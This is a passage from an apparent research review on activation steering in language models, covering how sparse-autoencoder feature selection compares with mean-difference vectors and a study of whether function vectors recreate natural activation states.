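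*From Input to Output* (2026) accounts for discarded concepts by measuring steering scores at every level of coverage, from a few concepts to all 500. A language model judged which features would steer well, using descriptions of both the texts that activate each feature and the changes it causes. On Gemma 2 2B, this method's average score was 30.5% higher than the output-score filter's and 23.2% higher than the score with no filter. If both percentages refer to the same measure, the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter here.

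Combinations of features have compared more favorably with mean-difference vectors than single features have. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* took the features that differed most between positive and negative examples and added others with similar directions. Without steering, Llama 2 7B succeeded on 38% of a set of sentiment tasks. A mean-difference vector raised this to 45%, and the best combination of features raised it to 67%. For avoiding toxic text, the corresponding figures were 63%, 68% and 85%. The advantage was smaller in Gemma 2 2B, where the mean-difference vector did slightly better on one of the three tasks.

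The ranking of features within such a combination may be unreliable. In the same study, the researchers kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from those ranked between 50 and 150. Some of the 32 sets they made this way steered better than the top 100 features.

### Does steering recreate a natural activation?

Feature names come from ordinary text, so they describe a steering vector best if steering puts the model into a state that ordinary text could also produce. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this idea, which they call the correspondence hypothesis.

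They began with an edit that does act like a natural state. They trained 7-billion-parameter language models to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. One bit of the state depended on the order of the moves. The researchers flipped this bit in the activation at the current state's token, without changing the written text. The models then applied the next move to the altered state in 80% and 91% of cases in the two versions of the task, compared with about 2% for random edits. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match. The edit had therefore replaced a value that the model was computing with, rather than simply pushing the model towards one answer.

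The steering experiments used function vectors, which are averages of selected attention heads' outputs on prompts with worked examples. One vector made a Qwen model turn verbs into the past tense, and another made a Llama model translate English into Spanish. Each test prompt had a correct version and a shuffled one, in which the examples had the wrong answers. If steering recreates the natural activation, copying the correct prompt's activation into the shuffled prompt at the steering layer should make the model do the task. Adding the function vector there should also work when it is shortened to the length of the natural difference between the two activations.

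The table gives the gain from each change as a share of the gain from copying the natural activations at the steering layer and every later layer. All changes apply only to the last token of the prompt.

| Change at the steering layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation copied in | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector at the length used for steering | 0.544 | 0.824 |

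Both predictions failed. The vectors worked only at 77 times the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. In Qwen, the effect barely depended on having the right direction. A function vector for another task and the average difference between correct and shuffled prompts did at least as well at the same length, with gains of 0.61 to 0.67, while a random direction reached 0.175. In Llama, none of these alternatives exceeded 0.085. The average difference is a mean-difference vector, so the same method produced a vector that worked in Qwen and failed in Llama.

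Shih and colleagues also added function vectors at the usual layer and subtracted them again at a later one. Subtracting them early removed the task-specific effect. The vector apparently has to stay in the residual stream for many layers, which suggests that no single early reader turns it into a lasting task state. Searching for readers in only the next few layers could therefore miss most of the effect.

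The study covers one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there. The failure of the copied activation is also not very surprising, because later heads could still read the wrong examples earlier in the prompt, and the natural task state may be spread over several tokens or layers. Vectors that researchers add at every token may not need to be so long.

When a steering vector is much longer than the natural difference, a correct list of its features can still give a poor prediction of what the model will do. Suppose a feature makes up only 2% of the vector's length, and the vector is 77 times as long as the natural difference. That feature is then about 1.5 times as long as the natural difference, so even a feature near the bottom of the list may have a large effect. The main features may be far stronger than in any of the text used to name them. Multiplying each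 coefficient by the steering strength and comparing the result with the feature's usual activation would show which names still apply.
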